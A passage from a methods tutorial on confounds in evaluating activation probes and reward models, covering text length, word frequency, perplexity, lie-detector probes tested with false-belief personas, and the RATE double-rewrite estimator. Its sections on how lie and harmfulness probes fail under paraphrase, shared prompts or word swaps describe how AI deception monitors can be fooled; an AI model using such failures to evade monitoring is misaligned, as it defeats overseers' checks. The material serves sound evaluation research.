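| Type-token ratio | 0.09 | 2.99 | −0.61 |
| Rarity of words | −1.51 | 5.28 | −0.91 |
| Errors per word | −5.12 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Rarity is the average of 1/log(frequency + 1) over the words of an essay, with frequencies from a large collection of American English.

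Most of the large values are intended. The clear exception is the −1.06 for word count in the simplified essays, because the prompt asked GPT-4 Turbo to keep the original length. On a second set of essays, written by school pupils, the value was −0.71. A BERT model trained as a grader scored the simplified TOEFL essays 0.69 points lower on a five-point scale. The simpler language, the shorter length or both may have caused this drop.

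The −1.51 for word rarity after error correction is odder, because Wang, Hu and Zhao describe correction as leaving lexical complexity almost unchanged. This is probably because a misspelt word such as "passhine" hardly ever appears in a frequency list, so the formula scores it as extremely rare until GPT-4 Turbo corrects it to "passion". A surface measure can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the property it is named after, so it's worth reading a few of the texts behind any large value.

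For the bridge pairs, I would count tokens, words, sentences, first-person pronouns, negations and punctuation marks, and record the average log word frequency and the frequency of the rarest word. I would then measure frequency again without the hedges, which are part of the concept, to see whether the rewriter also changed the other words.

Cohen's *d* can understate a consistent difference between paired texts when the texts themselves vary widely. Suppose every hedged rewrite is three words longer than its original. If the standard deviation of text lengths is 6 words, *d* is 0.5, and if it is 12 words, *d* is 0.25. In both cases, the average difference in readout within pairs includes the effect of three extra words. Evaluations should therefore report *d* together with the average change per pair in the original units and the share of pairs that change in the same direction.

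### What to do about an imbalance

**Matching** keeps only texts or pairs of similar length, as Devbunova did with benchmark questions and user messages. Matching average lengths isn't enough. Suppose half of the originals have 20 tokens and half have 380, while every rewrite has 200. Both groups average 200 tokens, but if each token has an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, at least one token would cross it in 58% of the originals and 87% of the rewrites. This example is extreme, but *LLM or Human?* found that abstracts written or edited by language models varied less in length than human ones.

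A stricter method limits the difference in length within each pair. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) took real passages of 300 to 500 tokens and used rules to remove or replace the words that marked a concept, such as hedges. The two versions could differ by at most 25 tokens. This still allows a small but consistent difference in length, since removing hedges tends to shorten a passage. A 25-token limit would also be too loose for short texts, such as a single sentence about a bridge.

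When length and topic were controlled this closely, probes for hedging performed near chance on all three models that Agarwal tested. She concludes that the models' representations limit the probes' performance. I'm less sure, because her AUROC compares random hedged passages with random unhedged ones, and the other differences between passages could easily hide the effect of a few missing hedges. Comparing each passage with its own rewrite would be a more sensitive test. Still, the result suggests that when a certainty probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on badly matched texts, much of that score may come from the mismatch.

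Padding the shorter text keeps all the pairs, but it always changes more than length. It can make a sentence stiff, as in the padded bridge sentence used earlier, or add a fact, as in "The bridge, which crosses the harbour, opened in 1932". Padding at the end changes the last token, and padding anywhere dilutes the mean over tokens. Researchers can try several kinds of padding and check whether the results agree. They can also add the same padding to both texts in a pair, which doesn't remove the difference in length but shows whether the gap between their representations depends on how long the texts are.

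*Swapping words of equal frequency* avoids extra length. The control for "The bridge probably opened in 1932" could be "The bridge finally opened in 1932", provided that "finally" is about as common as "probably" and has as many tokens. But any substitute has its own meaning, and "finally" implies a delay. Frequency lists are also compiled from other text, which may differ from the model's training data. Like the rule that inserts "probably", the swap can't rule out that a probe detects only that word.

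Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used word swaps to test probes for harmful requests, but did not match the words' frequencies. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words and was meant to keep the grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on one pair of datasets, had labelled 99.5% of the test texts correctly, but it recognised only 20.6% of the swapped requests as harmless. The figure rose to 96.0% when GPT-4o paraphrased the swapped requests to remove their instruction-like form. The probe evidently relied more on the form of the request than on the harmful word, although GPT-4o may also have changed the vocabulary when paraphrasing.

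Regression adjustment changes no texts at all. For pair *i*, let *Dᵢ* be the fall in the readout and *ΔLᵢ* the number of words that the rewriter added, and fit

Dᵢ = α + γ ΔLᵢ + εᵢ

The intercept *α* estimates the fall for a hedge that adds no words, the slope *γ* is the effect of each extra word, and *εᵢ* is the part of the fall that the line doesn't explain. If bridge pairs with three extra words fall by 1.25 on average and those with six fall by 1.5, the slope is about 0.083 and *α* is 1.0. The regression can also include a term for the change in word frequency.

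This is convenient but fragile. If every rewrite adds exactly three words, the data can't separate the effect of the hedge from the effect of length. If all of them add between three and six, *α* is an extrapolation to an unobserved case, and it depends on the effect of length being linear, which it isn't under the maximum rule, for example. The number of extra words is also correlated with the kind of hedge, since "probably" is shorter than "though I am not sure", so part of the slope may really be a difference between hedges. Like the other remedies, regression can remove part of the concept if it adjusts for something that necessarily comes with the concept.

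Of the four, I'd start with a tight length limit in the rewriting prompt and use regression only for the small differences that remain.

### Predicting the label without the model

Researchers can test whether a remedy worked by training a simple classifier to predict the concept label from length and word frequency alone. The classifier should use the same training and test texts as the probe, with both members of each pair on the same side of the split. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.93 and the probe reaches 0.95, the probe's score is almost no evidence that the probe tracks certainty.

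The effect sizes (*d*) from the audit give a rough idea of the result. If a measure is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, using it alone gives an AUROC of Φ(|d|/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The word count of the simplified TOEFL essays, with a *d* of −1.06, would give about 0.77.

A tougher baseline counts which words appear in each text. *False Sense of Security* compared its probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. The classifier's accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%, while the probes exceeded 98%. For the certainty probe, a baseline like this would score very well for a legitimate reason, because it would learn the hedges themselves. It's therefore useful to run the baseline both with and without the hedging words. High accuracy without them means the rewriter has left other clues.

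A probe can look impressive against one baseline but not another. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested a probe that predicts which physics problems will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word counts, a margin described in the paper as large. But a model that combined several predictors that didn't use activations reached 0.705, and adding the activations raised this to 0.772. The 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137, so there may have been no real gain.

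A strong surface baseline doesn't prove that the probe uses length or word frequency, only that the test texts can't rule it out. A weak baseline can also be misleading. If every hedged rewrite is three words longer than its original but lengths vary widely across pairs, word count may give an AUROC of only 0.6, even though choosing the longer text in each pair would identify the hedged one every time. For paired data, the baseline should compare the two texts within each pair.

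If choosing the longer text is right for 85% of the bridge pairs, the other 15% can help test whether a probe relies on length. A probe that follows length will misrank most of them. A probe that still gives the hedged text the lower score in nine out of ten of these pairs can't be relying on length alone. The pairs may contain unusually short hedges, though, so they are worth checking by hand.

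## Fluency and likelihood

Two texts can match in length and vocabulary but differ in how predictable they are. For example, "Opened in 1932 the bridge" uses the same five words as "The bridge opened in 1932" but in an order that few people write. If a set of rewrites is consistently more or less predictable than the originals, predictability becomes another confound.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities over a text of *N* tokens:

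PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here *uᵢ* is the *i*th token. If the model assigns each token in the text a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10 regardless of the text's length, as though the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

For the invented bridge example, suppose that each word and comma is one token. The model gives the five tokens of "The bridge opened in 1932" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the average log-probability is −2.9, and the perplexity is exp(2.9), or about 18. Inventing probabilities for two hedged versions in the same way gives:

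| Sentence | Tokens | Probability of the whole sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932" | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 18 |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1932" | 6 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 28 |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1932, though I am not sure" | 12 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 11 |

The last clause makes the whole sentence 5,000 times less probable but cuts its perplexity by more than half, because the words of a stock phrase are easy to predict from one another. Adding a hedge can therefore make a text score worse on probability but better on perplexity, so an evaluation should state which measure it uses. Perplexity is usually the better choice for texts of different lengths. For comparisons within pairs, the average log-probability per token is safer, because a few bizarre texts with perplexities in the thousands can dominate an average of perplexities.

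### Fluent, likely, and likely to another model

People often use the same term for how fluent a text seems to a reader, how probable it is under the model being tested, and how probable it is under another model, but a text can rate high on one of these and low on another.

A language model can assign a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, and people on Earth rarely write about several moons. They tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on large collections of English sentences. No measure based on probability separated the pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences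 with an AUROC above 0.75, but when they compared two versions of nearly the same sentence, the grammatical one was more probable about 80% of the time. Pairing helps because it holds the message roughly constant. Adding a hedge changes the message, which is one reason two bridge sentences that annotators find equally natural can differ in probability.

A confound check needs the text's probability under the model being tested, because the readout comes from that model's activations. GPT-2's perplexity is a rough substitute. GPT-2 was trained on about 40 GB of text and Llama-3-70B on 15 trillion tokens, so a date that appears thousands of times in one training set may be missing from the other. The check should also use the same prompt that was used to collect the activations, since a sentence that is likely after one prompt can be very unlikely after another.

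Since rare words also raise perplexity, it helps to know how much of a difference comes from word frequency, which the last section covered. One of the measures that Hu and colleagues tested, the syntactic log-odds ratio, subtracts it:

SLOR = (1/N) Σ [log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) − log P(uᵢ)]

*P(uᵢ)* is the token's overall frequency. If hedged and confident sentences differ in perplexity but not in SLOR, the perplexity difference is mostly due to rarer words.

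### Truth probes on altered statements

Much of the evidence that predictability affects readouts comes from probes for truth, which try to separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements in four datasets and checked whether the separation survived. Their programs

- inserted one to five typos
- added a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
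- negated the statement
- rearranged the clauses to sound like Yoda
- translated the statement into French or Spanish.

The researchers tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activation at the last token. They also asked each model whether each statement was correct, and used the probability of its answer as a third readout.

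On simple true-or-false statements, two probes of Llama 3.1 8B and the model's own answer all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the average perplexity of the altered statements rose, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for the model's own answer. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which probe has which slope.

These slopes show the direction of the trend but not how much AUROC falls for a given rise in perplexity. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1. Theirs go down to −5.30, for Llama 3.1 70B on a set of exam questions.

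Comparisons between models are also risky, because the scale of perplexity differs from model to model. If two models lose the same amount of AUROC but perplexity rises ten times as much in one of them, that model's unstandardised slope will be ten times flatter. This might be why Gemma-3 4B looks so robust, with a slope of −0.07 compared with −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. A readout that starts near chance also cannot fall much, so Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes.

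Perplexity can't be the whole explanation. Translation barely changed it but reduced the AUROC more than the trend for the other alterations would predict. Exam subjects with lower perplexity also weren't more robust. Questions on US history had an average perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. The history questions were also more than ten times as long, so length may account for some of the difference.

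Haller and colleagues used perplexity as a stand-in for how unlike the training data a statement is. They checked this on an OLMo model, whose training data is public. Across versions of the dataset, perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in the training data. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable proxy, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

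### A probe that failed on paraphrases

The largest reported drop in probe performance comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026). Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. This was true whether the paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or were made by translating the question into another language and back.

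Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction is tied to the wording of the questions. But the same kind of probe transferred to exam questions from a different dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 for four of the five models. Those questions share far less wording with the training questions than paraphrases do, so a probe tied to wording should have failed on them too.

A mismatch between models may explain the result better. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the fine-tuned versions in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiments. Fine-tuning itself leaves strong traces, since a control probe could tell apart two versions trained on random data unrelated to honesty with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. If the honesty probe partly relied on traces of particular training runs, it could fail on new versions regardless of how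 the questions were worded. Running the original questions through the versions used in the paraphrase test would show whether the mismatch explains the result.

### Wording or familiarity?

If a probe really fails on altered text, the model's representation of truth may be tied to particular wordings, so that any rewording disrupts it. Or the representation may handle new wordings well but deteriorate when the text is unlike anything the model has seen. A typical paraphrase is both reworded and less familiar, so a probe's failure on it fits either explanation.

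To separate them, we can change wording and familiarity independently. Take the statement "Oslo is the capital of Norway". A rewriter can produce a dozen paraphrases, and we keep those whose perplexity under the tested model is close to the original's. To make the statement less familiar without rewording it, we can leave it intact and put it after a recipe for soup, with an equally long passage about capital cities as the control. The two explanations then predict different results:

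| Change to the text | If wording matters | If familiarity matters |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same perplexity | AUROC falls | AUROC holds |
| Same wording, higher perplexity | AUROC holds | AUROC falls |

The experiment should test both the original probe and one retrained on each kind of altered text. If only the original fails, the information is still present but in a different direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that fail in this way while truth remains linearly recoverable. Zolfaghari kept the original probe, while Haller and colleagues retrained theirs for every alteration, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Retraining can matter a lot for negated statements. Earlier research found that trained truth probes break down on them, but the probes Haller and colleagues retrained on them did as well as before.

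The other alterations give some support to both explanations. The AUROC fell after translation, which changes nearly every word without raising perplexity, and also after typos, which raise perplexity but keep most of the wording. Neither alteration cleanly separates the two explanations, because translation programs make mistakes and a typo in "Oslo" may remove the one word the model needed to judge the statement.

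Some truth probes transfer so well that they probably don't rely on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published probes with a classifier that used only the words and short phrases in each statement. After training on comparisons of numbers, that classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, which is chance, while the probes from two models scored 0.97. But when the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the classifier scored 0.00 and the probes only 0.07 and 0.55, so wording can still cause large errors in a probe's results.

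Poor paraphrases can also lower accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) had one model reword science questions for another, whose accuracy dropped by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some rewordings added or omitted information, which may explain part of the drop. The study measured answers rather than activations, but the same rewordings would also cause errors in a probe.

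### True answers are often the likelier ones

Unfamiliar text usually weakens a probe's readout for both labels. But when text with one label is consistently more likely than text with the other, a bad probe can look good by tracking likelihood. For example, chatbots learn to give true answers, so a probe that tracked only likelihood could appear to detect lies.

The most thorough test of this is *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026), in which three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, first as a helpful assistant and then as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Asked whether the Moon landing was staged, for example, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood. A language model screened the resulting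 8,916 answers, and the first author then checked by hand that each persona had stayed in character and each assistant answer was correct.

Human review could not remove the difference in likelihood between the true and false answers. The true answers had an average log-likelihood of −1.68, and the false ones −3.35. Averaged over the personas, the true answer was more likely in 83.1% of pairs, so always choosing the more likely answer would outperform many probes.

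Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. By this definition, a flat-earther persona who calls the Earth flat is lying, even though the character believes it. They use this definition because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

### Putting both answers under one prompt

In the original dataset, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers to each question after the persona prompt. For example, when the persona is a conspiracy theorist, half of the texts about the Moon landing now affirm that it happened and half deny it.

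This also reverses the difference in likelihood, because the model gave the false answer in that role. The true answer is now less likely, and it also breaks character.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the nine earlier probes they tested and for the probe they designed, with true answers as the positive class. The last three columns show separate tests, described below.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
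|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
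| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Its training texts paired the same facts with two opposite instructions, so only the instruction distinguished the labels. When both answers share a prompt, such a probe has little left to detect. This can't fully explain the drop, because another probe with nearly the same training data, but a different fitting method and layer, still scored 0.824.

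The probe in the fourth row was trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so it couldn't use the prompt as a shortcut, and its score hardly changed.

To check whether the probes had failed only because half of the answers were out of place, Von Klinski and colleagues moved both answers to the assistant prompt, where the false answers are out of place. The first probe then scored 0.819 and the "Did you lie?" probe 0.991, so out-of-place answers alone don't make these probes fail. It matters which answer is out of place, because likelihood and obedience to the prompt favour the true answer under the assistant prompt and the false one under the persona prompt. For the same reason, the high scores under the assistant prompt aren't evidence that the probes track truth.

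### Three tests that run truth against a confound

To find out what the probes were tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built three small datasets in which truth runs against one suspected confound.

In the *likelihood test*, the model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and most of the answers given are wrong. On the next question, the wrong answer was more likely than the right one in every pair, with average log-likelihoods of −0.001 for wrong answers and −4.383 for right ones.

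The *persona belief test* describes a character with a private false belief. For example, Nora thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her.

For the *compliance test*, the prompt specifies a format, and only the false answer follows it. If the question is 7 + 6 and the answer must be in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]".

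An AUROC near 0 on these tests means the probe reliably ranks the false answers as more truthful. That happened to most of the earlier probes on the compliance test. Results on the likelihood test varied more, and two probes in the table passed it perfectly. The probe that scored 0.399 did not, but this doesn't prove that it tracks likelihood. The wrong answer in that quiz also earns a point and continues a pattern, so the probe may be responding to either.

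The compliance test is also a poor predictor of how a probe will do on the personas. The probe with the worst compliance score in the table (0.032) had the best shared-prompt score of the earlier probes (0.901). This may be because breaking a rule about brackets is too different from breaking character.

To test whether likelihood affects the certainty probe's scores, researchers could keep the sentences the same and change the text before them. "The bridge opened in 1932" is the more likely continuation after a page of flat statements, but "The bridge probably opened in 1932" may be more likely after a page of hedged remarks. Suppose the confident sentence scores 1.5 higher than the hedged one after the first page and 0.5 higher after the second. If the difference in likelihood is the same size in both cases but reversed, certainty accounts for the average gap of 1.0, and likelihood adds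 0.5 after the first page and subtracts 0.5 after the second. People would have to rate the sentences in context, because the preceding page might also affect how sure the speaker sounds.

### A probe built to pass

Von Klinski and colleagues designed their own probe to avoid these confounds. They started with true and false statements like those used for the probe in the fifth row of the table, then added questions with a misleading instruction. For example, one prompt says to always answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers and labels "Yes" as honest, even though "No" follows the instruction and has a probability above 99%.

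The resulting probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. Its designers acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the training examples separate truth from likelihood and compliance much as the tests do. The persona results are better evidence, since none of the personas appeared in training. Under the shared prompt, adding the misleading instructions raised the AUROC from 0.885 to about 0.98. But on Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt and scored only 0.693 for the *Harry Potter* wizard.

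### Passing every test and still failing

A probe can pass such tests and still fail under a different prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance. It also scored 1.000 on the personas with their original prompts, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounds they haven't identified.

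A score of 0.171 is far enough below chance to suggest that the probe was tracking something consistently. It may have been identifying lies from the character's point of view. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round contradicts his own beliefs, so the probe may treat the true answer as the lie. The persona belief test might miss this because it only describes Nora's belief, whereas the other prompts make the model play the character. If this is right, the probe detects a different kind of lying from the one von Klinski and colleagues defined.

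Failing the tests didn't reliably predict failure on the personas either. Another probe, made from a single pair of "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 0.257 for likelihood and 0.001 for persona belief on the same Gemma model, but it reached 0.916 under the shared persona prompt.

Passing tests for named confounds doesn't prove that a readout is valid, because each test covers only one confound in one form. The certainty probe could pass separate tests for length, word frequency and likelihood, yet still misread as uncertain a polite expert who is sure of the date and says "I think you'll find it opened in 1932."

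## Separating the concept's effect from the rewriter's

Checks for length, word frequency and likelihood cover only the confounds that somebody has thought to measure. A rewriter may also correct spelling, tidy punctuation or replace a plain verb with a grander one, and nobody can list all such changes in advance. Researchers can instead estimate the combined effect of these unintended changes and subtract it from the measured effect.

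### Two effects in one comparison

In the invented bridge experiment, only the hedged sentences came from a language model, so the score can fall for two reasons:

original − hedged rewrite = effect of certainty + effect of being rewritten

Rewriters change more than the target attribute, even when told not to. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos too. In one example from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), a model added filler phrases that lengthened the sentences and raised the text's reading level from US school grade 9.9 to 12.6.

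The effect of rewording is easily mistaken for the effect of a concept. In an experiment from *Compared to What?*, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when the patient's gender changed, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The first figure alone is therefore little evidence of sensitivity to gender. *Compared to What?* also reanalysed a medical benchmark that had reported effects of gender and writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and a 5% threshold would produce about six by chance.

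### Rewriting twice

RATE (Reber et al., ICML 2025) runs both texts in the comparison through the rewriter. It estimates how much an attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score. In the paper's notation, *R(y)* is the reward for text *y*, and *Re(y, w)* is a rewrite of *y* with the attribute present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0).

They compare three estimators. The naive one uses no rewrites and subtracts the average reward of texts without the attribute from the average of texts with it. The other two work text by text. For a text that has the attribute, they are

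single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The full procedure is:

1. Label each text as having or lacking the attribute.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the attribute again in the resulting text.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
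5. Average the differences separately for texts that began with the attribute and texts that began without it, then combine the two averages in proportion to the size of each group.

The original's own score never enters the estimate. The extra rewrite is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### A film review with typos

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

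| Version | Starts with a vowel? | Typos? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized initial vowels. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither text it compares has typos.

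A second review, without typos, began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "My ex-girlfriend" in the second. Both rewrites contain the error, so it also cancels when they are compared. The rewards were −5.2 for the original, −5.2 for the first rewrite and −5.1 for the second, which gives a single-rewrite estimate of 0 and a double-rewrite estimate of −0.1.

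### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a text's properties into the target attribute *W*, properties *Z* that the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and properties *ξ* that it may alter, such as spelling. They make two assumptions:

- *Errors don't depend on direction.* After a rewrite, *ξ* has the same distribution whether the rewriter added the attribute or removed it.
- *Effects add up.* The reward is a sum, *a(W, Z) + b(ξ)*, so spelling has the same effect on the reward whatever the attribute's value.

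Let *ξ₀*, *ξ₁* and *ξ₂* be the alterable properties of the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite. For a text that starts with the attribute, the true effect is *a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)*, and the estimates are

single rewrite = true effect + b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)

double rewrite = true effect + b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁)

In the first review, *b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)* is the −2.0 for the typos. The second line has no such bias, because *ξ₁* and *ξ₂* come from the same distribution and so have equal effects on average.

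The theorem shows that under these assumptions, with bounded rewards and randomly sampled texts, RATE's estimates are correct on average and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as many texts would halve it. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions only as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a valid answer. The theorem doesn't establish whether the conditions hold for a particular rewriter and attribute.

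### How well it worked

As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelt words in the vowel-initial reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, which should hardly affect the classifier's score. Reber and colleagues started with a balanced set of about 9,000 film reviews, then increased the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and correspondingly reduced the share of negative reviews that were long. The naive estimate rose as the correlation between length and sentiment increased, while RATE's stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero but drifted downwards.

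The typo experiment is therefore the main evidence that the second rewrite is necessary, but Reber and colleagues had deliberately planted an error that GPT-4o was known to correct. The formulas explain why a single rewrite did better elsewhere. If half of the texts start with the attribute, a rewriting effect common to both groups raises one group's estimate as much as it lowers the other's, so it cancels out in the average. It does not cancel out when the originals in the two groups differ in something that the rewriter alters, as they did when only one group had typos, or when researchers rewrite in only one direction, as the bridge probe's developers did.

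### Length bias in reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that the naive estimator gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One developer had built a reward model partly to correct this bias in an earlier model, but by RATE's estimate the improvement was smaller than it first appeared.

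One of their examples shows how the artefact can arise. A short answer about the history of shooting games, written without capital letters, received a reward of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version received 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the reward fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain seems to have come from tidier writing rather than the added length.

Length may still have an effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite on reward models and language-model judges and found that they preferred the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time, where 50% would be indifference. A win percentage doesn't measure the size of the reward differences, so this result is compatible with a small real effect.

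It's also doubtful that their rewrites changed only length. In their example, the short answer says that exercise "improves cardiovascular health", while the long one says that people "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", which adds a hedge and jargon. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. If shortening removes these additions, rewriting twice won't cancel their effect.

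### Errors that reverse along with the concept

The bridge probe has the same problem in the other direction. The rewriter lengthens a sentence when it adds a hedge and shortens it when it removes one, so RATE would compare a hedged sentence of eleven words with a confident one of five. Suppose the twice-rewritten confident sentences score 1.5 on average and the hedged ones 0.6. RATE then estimates an effect of 0.9, which excludes the rewriter's general habits but includes the effect of the extra words. That figure is acceptable as an estimate of the total effect of hedging, but it's too large as an estimate of the effect at a fixed length.

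Reber and colleagues recommend comparing the rewards of the original and twice-rewritten texts. Both have the same value of the attribute, so a difference in reward reveals that rewriting changed something else. This check can't detect changes that the second rewrite undoes. For example, a bridge sentence that goes from five words to eleven and back to five would pass.

Tighter instructions can reduce the rewriter's unintended changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model find the exact words that express a behaviour, then uses separate prompts to add or remove it. Both prompts instruct the rewriter to preserve length and style and to change other words only when coherence requires it. Comparing the results of the two prompts would also show whether the effect differs between adding the behaviour and removing it.

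Some changes can't be reversed. In another of Reber and colleagues' examples, a summary of treatments for anxiety received a reward of 0.164. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which received 0.047. When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o replied with a request for more details, which received 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate for helpfulness is 0.117 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.007. The single-rewrite estimate is surely closer to the truth here, because the first rewrite deleted information that the second couldn't recover.

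This wasn't the only such case. For the seven helpful answers in that printed sample, the single-rewrite estimates average 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimates average almost exactly zero. Seven texts are far too few to estimate an effect, but they are a reason to read the rewrites before trusting RATE on attributes that involve adding or deleting content. Hedging is safer in this respect if the rewriter keeps the date.

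First and second rewrites may also differ in ways unrelated to the attribute. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models paraphrase a text repeatedly, they settle into alternating between two forms, so that odd-numbered paraphrases resemble one another, as do even-numbered ones. Two rewrites that reverse an attribute may behave differently from a long chain of paraphrases, but the possibility is easy to guard against. If second rewrites score higher than first rewrites by some constant *c*, RATE's estimate is too high by *c* for texts that began with the concept and too low by *c* for the rest. These errors cancel in the average if there are equal numbers of each. With 800 confident sentences and 200 doubtful ones, the average would be off by 0.6*c*.

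### When effects don't add up

RATE can also be misleading when the rewriter's changes alter how strongly the readout responds to the concept. This happens when a probe's score is averaged over tokens, because a hedge shifts the average less in a longer sentence. In the earlier pooling example, "probably" lowered the average by 1.0 in a six-token sentence, but it would lower it by only 0.5 in a twelve-token one. If the rewriter doubles the length of every sentence, whether it is adding or removing the hedge, its errors don't depend on direction, but RATE's estimate will be 0.5 when the effect in the original six-token sentences is 1.0.

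As long as errors are the same in both directions, RATE's 0.5 is still a correct estimate of the concept's effect, but only in text written by the rewriter. That might be acceptable for a probe that will monitor a chatbot, but less so for one that will be applied to letters from patients.

### What carrying RATE over to probes would assume

The theorem's proof works for any bounded number computed from a text, so a probe score can replace *R*. But the assumptions about errors and additivity would need checking again, because Reber and colleagues tested RATE only on reward models and a sentiment classifier. Even a linear probe doesn't guarantee additivity, because its input activations are complicated functions of the text.

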